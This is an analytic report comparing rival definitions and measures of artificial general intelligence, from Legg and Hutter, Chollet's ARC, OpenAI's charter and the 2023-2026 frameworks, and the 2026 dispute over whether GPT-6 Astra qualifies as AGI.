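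This ranking depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. On a different machine, with the rules of chess built in, 2 bits might be enough to describe chess while the button game takes 9. The weights become 1/4 and 1/512, the specialist scores 0.25, and the learner scores 0.0018. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine can lengthen any description by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always run a program that imitates the other. But in this example, changes of no more than 10 bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of machine to matter little for agents that do well in very many environments, and they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to settle on one.

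The score also cannot be calculated. To be sure of finding the shortest program that produces a description, you would have to run all the shorter candidates, and some of them never stop. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists this as one of the measure's two major limitations and therefore looks at computable substitutes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also offers one. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results. They compare this to testing whether a sequence is random, where no set of tests can check for every possible pattern, but that isn't a reason to change the definition of "random".

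A more damaging objection concerns the weights. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) argues that they favour the simplest problems very heavily and don't measure difficulty. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe counts about 10<sup>30</sup> times less. Legg and Hutter had already distinguished complexity from difficulty. An environment could be enormously complicated and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. They want to know whether an agent prefers simple explanations, so they weight environments by the length of their descriptions. This justifies the weights for their purpose, but surgery and contract law would still count for almost nothing. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs. The formula ranks agents but doesn't define a human-level score, so it can't show when a machine has reached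 human level.

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores speed. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits as long as necessary, so Dennett's two machines, which run the same program at speeds a million times apart, would get the same score. Legg and Hutter left speed out on purpose. They thought that adding limits on computing resources to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", and argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But an agent that needs less experience to learn does score higher, because it starts earning rewards sooner.

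### How much practice a system needs

François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for one scale that fits all agents. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, describes how specialised people are. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than a computer following one of the simplest rules available. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also swim and play basketball, but would be useless on most planets. He wants to measure machines on the range of tasks that matter to people.

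Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for the knowledge a system starts with (its priors), its experience, and how far the test differs from the practice. Skill is only what intelligence produces. He writes that developers with unlimited priors or data can "buy" as much skill as they want at any one task.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses intelligence as the speed of gaining a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required. Suppose two programs each start with 1,000 bits of relevant knowledge and learn a new card game until they win 80 percent of their games. Program A needs another 4,000 bits of useful experience and program B needs 79,000. Dividing the skill by the total bits gives 0.8/5,000 for A and 0.8/80,000 for B, so A is sixteen times as intelligent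 at this game, though you couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. If a programmer wrote 80,000 bits of strategy into program C and gave it no practice, C would also win 80 percent of its games and get the same intelligence score as B.

That sum leaves out the third allowance, generalisation difficulty. Chollet starts with the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases and measures the length of the shortest addition that would make it pass the test. He divides this by the length of the shortest program that passes the test, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If the practice solution already passes, the difficulty is 0, and the task has not required the system to adapt to anything.

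Chollet uses points on a line to show that the shortest rule for past cases can be poor preparation for cases of a new kind. A program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that keeps both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet adds that a ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way of getting the most sweets would not be well educated. Compression can therefore be a misleading measure of understanding.

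Chollet's formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. The ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They assume only knowledge he considers innate, which is that the world contains objects and that some things act towards goals, plus the basics of number and geometry. They use no words or learned symbols, not even arrows. On the latest version, which uses games, ARC Prize scored GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent before GPT-6 Astra did much better.

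Even a perfect ARC score doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because it doesn't account for what a model learned before the test. In 2019 he wrote that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test". A language model has read far more than any person could, but only the reading that helps with the puzzles should count against it, and nobody knows how much that is. Someone who thinks Astra did well can reply that most of its reading is irrelevant to unfamiliar games, which is why ARC Prize makes the games unfamiliar.

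Chollet's definition also counts a training procedure for games as an intelligent system, but the network it produces as only a "skill program", a fixed record of what the system had learned. By that standard, oddly, DeepMind's chess network has skill but no intelligence. A language model that learns from its notes and its conversation is harder to classify. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether our everyday notion of intelligence is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet had already said that he was not offering the "one true" definition and wanted one that researchers could act on.

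### Most of the work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its usefulness, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American). This definition has the advantage of needing no theory of intelligence. If machines could do most jobs better than people, the effects would be enormous whether or not psychologists considered the machines intelligent.

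The charter doesn't say how to measure "most" work or which humans a system must outperform. Suppose there were ten kinds of work, and machines beat people at six of them, but those six earned only 45 percent of all wages. Machines would then outperform people at most work if you count kinds of work, but at less than half if you count pay. Similarly, a system could easily beat the average accountant without beating a good one. Unlike most other definitions, this one seems to include physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, because it is "economically valuable", but it seems to exclude unpaid work such as raising your own children.

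Small differences in wording also affect which systems count as AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a definition that they describe as similar to the OpenAI charter's, but it requires performance "at or above human level" and does not mention autonomy. A system that exactly equalled people at most paid work, with someone supervising each step, would therefore meet RAND's definition but not OpenAI's. Both definitions are less demanding than HLMI, the survey term for machines that beat people at every task.

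The charter does not specify a test. One approach would be to give people and machines the same paid assignments and have judges compare the results without knowing who did what. Another would be to track whether employers replace workers, but employment figures are a poor guide to ability. A law might require a human signature, customers might prefer a human teacher, or employers might take years to reorganise around a machine that could already do the job.

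The list of valuable work also changes. Firms once paid rooms full of people to do arithmetic, until calculators took over that work. If today's list leaves out arithmetic because nobody earns a living from it, machines get no credit for doing it, and the same could happen with each job they take over. Fixing the list at some date would solve this but leave out new kinds of work.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object to confusing intelligence with economic value, since the iPhone has made billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They are responding to a reported proposal by OpenAI and Microsoft to define AGI by the profit it makes. The example counts against that proposal but hardly counts against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most work. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a separate name,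 "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost everything better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, no longer expects a clear point at which AI meets the charter's definition of AGI. He said in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed to him "like a moment in time" and that people would probably disagree even about the year it was reached.

### Levels of ability among skilled adults

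Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace a single threshold for general intelligence with a scale. Their *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. The first is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. The second is to measure both generality, the range of tasks, and performance, how well the system does each one. The others are to focus on mental tasks, including learning new skills; to count what a system could do even if nobody has put it to use; to choose tasks that people value; and to describe stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

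Crossing performance with generality gives a grid. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | How well it performs | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | Websites that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | Better than at least 50 percent of skilled adults | Siri | None |
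| 3. Expert | Better than at least 90 percent | Dall-E 2, an image generator | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | Better than at least 99 percent | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Most people who talk about AGI mean something like the general column at level 2, "competent". A system at this level matches at least half of skilled adults at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Skilled adults are people who can already do the task, so a system that translates from Polish is compared only with people who can translate from Polish. Nobody is as good as the typical translator, programmer, tax adviser and composer at once, so a level 2 general system would have a broader range of skills than any person who has ever lived, which the name "competent" understates.

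A calculator beats every person at multiplication, so judged by what it can do, it belongs at level 5 in the narrow column of the table. Morris and her colleagues put it at level 0 because they don't count calculator software as AI. That seems to be a judgment about how it works, which their first principle rules out.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a further objection, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how different those tasks are from each other. Their scale would place AlphaFold and a language model several levels apart, whereas the DeepMind grid has only two columns. Neither the scale nor the grid settles how to count tasks. Morris told Scientific American that choosing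 the right tasks for comparing machines with people is still "an active area of research".

### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

Psychologists had a definition of general intelligence long before computer scientists looked for one. Many identify it with g, the factor that people's scores on different mental tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without mentioning this work. One difficulty in applying g to AI is that it comes from comparing the scores of many people, so a machine tested alone has no g.

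Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the sceptic Gary Marcus, define an AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". They base their measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and many narrower ones. Researchers developed the theory over a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and his colleagues adapt such tests for machines and give each of ten abilities 10 percent of the total score, with 100 percent meaning AGI.

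| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete? | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on the spot | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add to a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
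| Storing long-term memories | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Say "hello" as soon as you have read an instruction | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the definition's website, so no 2026 model has an official score. The table shows where a later model could gain points. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics because the test covers only what a well-educated adult can do, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would earn nothing extra. Of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, ten are for storing memories, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, retrieval and vision.

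Speed counts for as much of the score as reasoning. It is measured by ten small tests worth one point each, such as reaction time, reading speed and quick sums. GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned only the points for reading, writing and arithmetic, because GPT-4 couldn't handle images or sound and GPT-5 was slow with them. A pocket calculator could presumably earn the point for quick sums. Someone who reasons soundly about everything but takes a week over each problem would lose most of the ten points and could never reach 100 percent. Psychologists include speed because some people are consistently faster than others on these tests, a pattern that may not hold for machines.

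It is harder to settle whether workarounds for a model's inability to store memories should count toward its memory score. Companies give the model very long texts to read each time or let it search for what it needs. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think these create a brittle illusion of generality, and would prefer a model whose own network keeps changing with experience. GPT-6 Astra's success with the ARC games depended heavily on software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Much of that may be a contortion by their standard, but it is memory to someone who only wants to know whether the system can remember.

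*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a single total can mislead, since a system could score 90 percent and still have something like amnesia, and recommends reporting all ten scores. Equal weights are also only one choice. If storing memories counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to about 44. If the ten scores were multiplied together, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

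Legg and Hutter raised a more basic objection to this kind of test in 2007. IQ tests work on people because nobody is merely a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions, but a computer program might be. One program written in 2003 earned a respectable IQ score and was nearly useless at anything else. Hendrycks and his co-authors try to guard against this by listing tasks instead of fixed questions. Testers are supposed to reword the questions, use the best new ones available, and judge whether the system can do the task in general. As a result, different testers may give the same system different scores.

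The "adult" standard is also higher than it sounds. According to the paper, a score of 100 percent describes someone who has mastered every ability on the list. Many well-educated people would fall short. A blind professor would lose nearly all the points for vision, yet nobody would say that the professor lacked general intelligence.

### Google DeepMind's framework of 2026

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, argue that earlier tests don't cover the full range of human thought and lack solid comparisons with people. Their examples of earlier attempts are Chollet's and Hendrycks's. They too have ten headings:

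- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition

The last two combine the other eight.

The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks under each of ten headings, using questions its developers have never seen, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the share of people the system beat under each heading. The result is a profile of ten figures, with no total score.

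Burnell and colleagues would expect a system that beat 99 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at social cognition to struggle with some things that most people can do. They would expect a system that beat more than half of the people sampled in all ten cognitive abilities to do well in many real situations. Even scores at the 99th percentile in all ten wouldn't be conclusive for them, because no sample captures everything people can do. They never name a profile that counts as AGI, and all the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Good tests don't yet exist for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

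Legg co-wrote the new framework nearly twenty years after he and Hutter called their measure "in no way anthropocentric", yet the new framework measures machines against people throughout. This makes it less universal but usable, because researchers can recruit a thousand adults, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity in the older measure cannot be computed. Some machines can already sense distance with lasers, as the paper notes, but that ability does not fit a list drawn from human psychology.

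Burnell and colleagues treat speed differently from Hendrycks. They want testers to record response times for everything, but they leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network connection. They also disagree with Hendrycks about tools. They think testers should examine the whole system, because developers build models and tools together and often don't reveal how. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. If the system can search the internet, a test of its historical knowledge only shows that it can search. Their partial solution is to give the human sample the same tools.

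### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it looks at | Must the system learn? | Must it act physically? | Whom it is compared with | Does speed or cost count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Behaviour | In effect, yes | No | Nobody | No, though learning from less experience helps |
| Chollet, 2019 | Behaviour, given the system's starting knowledge | Yes, it is the whole definition | No | People, for the range of tasks | Only the amount of experience |
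| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Results of work | Not stated | Not excluded | "Humans", unspecified | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Behaviour | Yes | No | Adults skilled at each task | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Behaviour, discounting workarounds | Yes, for 10% of the score | No | A well-educated adult | Speed is 10% of the score |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | Behaviour of the whole system | Yes | Movement is on the list | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Recorded separately |

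Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance. It failed under the DeepMind levels, Hendrycks's ability-based definition and Chollet's efficiency-based one, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not hold for the models of late 2026. The disagreement among the definitions doesn't depend on the choice of models, because they measure different things.

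How a system works internally plays only a minor part in these definitions. Chollet has to account for what a system started with, and Hendrycks considers whether it stores a memory or looks it up. Both considerations bear on whether a system grasps how something works, since one that adapts after little practice probably does. No definition in the table requires the system's symbols to mean anything to it, which is what Searle meant by understanding. Morris and her colleagues explicitly say that an AGI need not think or understand as people do, or be conscious.

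Legg and Hutter answered Searle and Block by name. They wrote that understanding is of no practical concern to them if it makes no difference to what an agent achieves, and that their score already reflects it if it does. They also accepted that an agent like Block's machine, which looks everything up, would score the same as a clever one if it succeeded across a huge range of environments.

Suppose a program met all of these definitions, and the man in Searle's locked room carried it out by hand. He would give the same answers as a computer, but much later. His score would be the same under Legg and Hutter's formula, because the environment waits for each action, and under Chollet's, because it counts practice but not time. He would lose the points for speed under Hendrycks's definition, and no employer would pay for such slow replies. He would therefore fail some of the definitions, but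 only because he is slow. Someone who agrees with Searle could accept that a fast computer running the same program meets them all and still deny that it understands anything.

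## Why there is no agreed definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he said that no contract depended on the term any more and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler takes this to mean, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

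Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI", and that Huang was replying to this.

Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". In a comment that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus still said the model, Astra, looked "pretty impressive" and noted that it builds symbolic models of the world, an approach he had urged for years.

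Information Age asked two Australian academics about the claims, and they objected for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales thinks the claim is false, and is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks no definition is stable enough to judge the claim by. These objections are hard to reconcile, because a trivial failure counts against Astra only under a definition that rules out such failures. If Johnson is right, Walsh's examples can't refute the claim.

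### The verdicts on Astra

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Other people have, and how well Astra does depends on whose is used.

The table below includes two definitions not mentioned earlier in this report. The consultancy Forrester wrote its own in 2025 and applied it in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten things an AGI should be able to do. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions three: writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. The table also includes the standard that Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) used in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published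 in Nature, to argue that earlier models already qualified as AGI.

| Whose definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no human level |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | AGI must learn any skill a person can, as efficiently; Astra has shown this only in simple games |
| OpenAI's charter | No verdict | Nobody has compared Astra with workers across most paid work |
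| Morris and colleagues | No verdict | No agreed set of tasks exists for the comparison with skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Astra would need full marks for storing long-term memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | No verdict | They name no profile that counts as AGI |
| Huang, in March 2026 | Not yet | AGI must be able to create a billion-dollar company |
| Marcus and Brundage | No | Most obviously because of the screenplay |
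| The forecasting site Metaculus | No | AGI must also have robotic skills, such as assembling a model Ferrari |
| Forrester | Yes | It meets the first of four stages, "competent" AGI |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Weaker models already met their standard |

Hendrycks and his co-authors haven't published a score for Astra, so the verdict under their definition is an inference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work on a long job. Hendrycks's team treats searching for stored text as a workaround. If they gave Astra a zero for storing memories, as they did GPT-5, it could score at most 90 percent.

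The work test results don't settle whether Astra meets the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, because they don't show how well people would do on the same tests. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a large improvement over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1 percent, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam.

Huang didn't mention his billion-dollar standard in September. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could meet it in theory, but that until somebody sees such a company "it's a hypothetical". Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) describes a more modest attempt, a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran alone. The AI approved staff leave too readily, and the shop fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

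Forrester's "yes" is weaker than it sounds. Its three criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools. It reports that Astra is "just barely over the thresholds" for two of them and calls collaboration "the thin leg". Forrester's first stage also requires only that a system act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which would usually be called narrow AI.

The Marcus and Brundage list, by contrast, is too demanding. Roytburg presents it as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but it includes writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester similarly objects that several items look more like superintelligence.

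### The case that AGI came before Astra

Chen and his co-authors, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, published their argument in February 2026. We don't give people a single decisive test of general intelligence. We gather evidence and raise our estimate as it mounts up, and the four propose doing the same for machines. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence:

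1. At the Turing-test level, the system is literate and can hold an adequate conversation.
2. At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
3. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the best language models had met the first two, and they don't require the third because few people ever reach it. They use people as the model of general intelligence but argue that many human qualities aren't essential to it. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

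Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses good performance with intelligence, since very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, yet nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident answers.

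The study of news sources shows a real difference in judgment. The pigeons are a poorer comparison because they had only one skill. Chen's argument depends on the variety of what models can do, and the performance is harder to explain away as a trick when the same system also writes contracts and proves theorems.

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also accuse Chen's side of changing what AGI means. They say it originally meant flexible competence in many environments, and that others later redefined it in economic terms. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions, and the earliest known one, from Mark Gubrud in 1997, already mixed mental ability with useful work.

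Some of their evidence has dated quickly. They wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and solved open mathematical problems mostly by rapidly recombining existing techniques. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is hard to reconcile with the first claim, though it built on a human strategy. The claim that models depend on people to set their tasks and check their results holds up better, because OpenAI's staff guided the agents throughout.

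*Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different criticism, that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that raises different expectations. Someone might agree that a model has general intelligence in the ordinary sense that most people have it, and still deny that it is the machine companies have promised investors.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the reason there is no agreed definition of AGI is that people need the term for different purposes. Aguilera Briones lists four: giving a public verdict on whether AGI has arrived, giving people a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering safety measures early. A definition that suits one purpose can be bad for another. Someone who wants AGI to trigger precautions should prefer a definition that errs toward being met too soon, while a judge deciding who owes what needs one that rarely counts a system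 as AGI by mistake.

The field's terms are also used to raise money, which doesn't require a precise definition. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 workshop, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the proposal was meant to win funding and didn't try to define intelligence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes AGI being used the same way on a larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion from SoftBank and others, explicitly to pay for AGI research.

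Economists look for growth. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia told Roytburg that a true AGI should raise interest rates, because each extra percentage point of growth should raise real rates by about a point. Growth of 10 percent would therefore mean real rates of around 10 percent. Rates barely moved when Astra came out. This is a sensible test of whether investors expect an economic transformation, but a machine could be generally intelligent for years before it changed the growth rate.

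Definitions of AGI differ as much in how they compare machines with people as in their purpose. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson asks which humans, and smarter at what. Walsh compares Astra with an eight-year-old at easy tasks, while Marcus and Brundage compare it with a prizewinner at a hard one. ARC Prize used ordinary members of the public as its comparison group.

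Definitions of general intelligence often leave out how reliable a system has to be. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete jobs of up to 12 hours by itself with a 50 percent success rate, but only jobs of up to 70 minutes at 80 percent. People who accept both figures can still disagree about whether Astra matches a human worker, because they tolerate different failure rates.

People also disagree about what counts as part of the system. Forrester includes the software that raised Astra's score on the ARC games, while ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without it. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents count as one system, it isn't clear whether the fair comparison is with one mathematician or with 10,000.

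The tests also become outdated as models improve. In May 2026 the models that ARC Prize analysed scored under 1 percent on the ARC games. Four months later Astra had nearly completed them, and ARC Prize began looking for a harder test, perhaps of open-ended invention. Forrester accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts in this way, and Marcus's lists give the charge some support. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five benchmarks of intelligence and said that passing three would be enough for AGI (Marcus 2022). His later list with Brundage has ten items.

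The charge is unfair to ARC Prize, which said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Replacing a test is reasonable if a system can pass it without the ability it was meant to detect. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed the Turing test this way, by exploiting its judges' gullibility. But if a critic replaces every test that a machine passes and never says what result would be convincing, nobody can check the critic's claim.

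Many people who make these claims also stand to gain from them. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and holds $99 billion in shares of its own customers. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to go public. Huang doesn't seem attached to the milestone, since TechSpot reports that he called it senseless on an earnings call shortly before his post. The post didn't lift Nvidia's share price, which fell 2 percent on the next trading day.

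Sceptics have interests as well. Demis Hassabis, who according to Tom's Guide told an interviewer that AGI was still two or three years away, runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. Financial interests are a reason to ask for a definition and evidence, and Marcus was right to ask Huang for both, but they don't show that anyone is wrong.

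OpenAI was more cautious than Huang. Its launch posts listed test results without using the term AGI, and on the day of Huang's post its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. Huxiu notes that OpenAI's executives had given three different answers about how close the company was to AGI.

### Could the argument ever end?

Two people who agree on everything Astra can do may still disagree about what "AGI" requires, and no further fact about Astra would settle their disagreement. The continuing debate therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu concludes that it does, reasoning that people would stop arguing if a system had really crossed the line.

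Aguilera Briones explains the lack of an agreed definition with an idea from the British philosopher W. B. Gallie. In 1956 Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy, which people keep disputing even when they are well informed and arguing in good faith. He set several conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets some of them better than others.

- **The word must be a term of praise for an achievement.** AGI mostly is, as Brockman's "Welcome" suggests, though some people use it mainly as a warning.
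- **The achievement must have several parts, which people can weigh differently.** Hendrycks's ten abilities and OpenAI's paid work are different weightings of what people can do.
- **It must be open to change as circumstances change.** The successive ARC tests are an example.
- **Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word.** Brockman plainly does, and so does Marcus.
- **All sides must trace the concept back to an example that they all accept.** This is the doubtful one, and Aguilera Briones leaves it open.
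- **Continued argument must plausibly improve what the example stood for.** The tests have improved through criticism, but it is hard to say the same of the word.

People are the obvious candidate for the shared example, and Chen and his co-authors treat them as one. But Yann LeCun denies that people are generally intelligent, and Legg and Hutter designed their measure so that it wouldn't refer to people. People also aren't artificial, so they can't be an example of AGI. Supporters of democracy can point to actual societies they admire, but nobody can point to a machine that everyone accepts as AGI.

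Gallie's idea therefore fits only partly. Some of the dispute is also more ordinary, because people are using one name for several things. Chollet's definition concerns how quickly a system learns, and the one in OpenAI's charter concerns what it can do at work. If each had a separate name, there would be much less to argue about. Huang and Marcus would still disagree, though, because they are arguing about who gets to use a prestigious label, which does look like the kind of dispute Gallie described.

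Aguilera Briones predicts only that better AI won't be enough to settle the matter. This seems right for systems as uneven as today's, which meet one definition and fail another. But people would have much less to dispute if a machine met every definition in the table, including the screenplay and model Ferrari requirements.

### What to do about the word

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. By the time of Astra he was calling it an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said that AGI was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the description but added that the term still meant something to OpenAI, which needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

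Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as their overall goal. They argue that the term is not only vague but also creates an illusion of consensus and makes choices about values look like technical ones. They want researchers to name specific goals, pursue several kinds of goal at once, and involve more people in choosing them. For example, a hospital that wants fewer missed cancers can set that goal and measure its progress without deciding whether its software is generally intelligent.

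Dropping the term AGI still leaves the question of whether machines will soon match humans in every domain. Altman says that OpenAI's staff now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", but "superintelligence" has no agreed threshold either. Forrester, which sells planning sessions to its clients, defends keeping the label AGI because it changes behaviour. It tells those clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model" and see whether their plans change.

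Another option is to fix one measurable definition. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that without one, nobody can see how far today's systems are from human ability. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Many people objected, but astronomers had an international body that could hold the vote. The Next Web points out that AGI has no agreed definition, no independent test and no regulator to certify it.

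A fixed definition can also become outdated. According to Longterm Wiki, the Metaculus criteria include the model Ferrari and two written tests, one of academic knowledge and one of programming. Because these criteria are fixed and public, anyone can check whether a system has met them. But the written tests reflect what seemed hard when the question was set, and the model car now affects the outcome more than it probably would if the criteria were written today. Aguilera Briones raises a further difficulty with human intelligence tests. A memory test that psychologists have checked on thousands of people may measure something else when a machine takes it.

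A more modest rule would require speakers to state their definition each time. The AGI Society was in effect asking for this when it complained about Huang and Brockman. The rule is easy to follow and would have made their claims checkable, but it lets speakers pick the definition that gives the answer they want. It works better if they publish the definition before the model comes out, as Forrester did thirteen months ahead. Even then, somebody has to decide whether meeting the definition "just barely" is enough.

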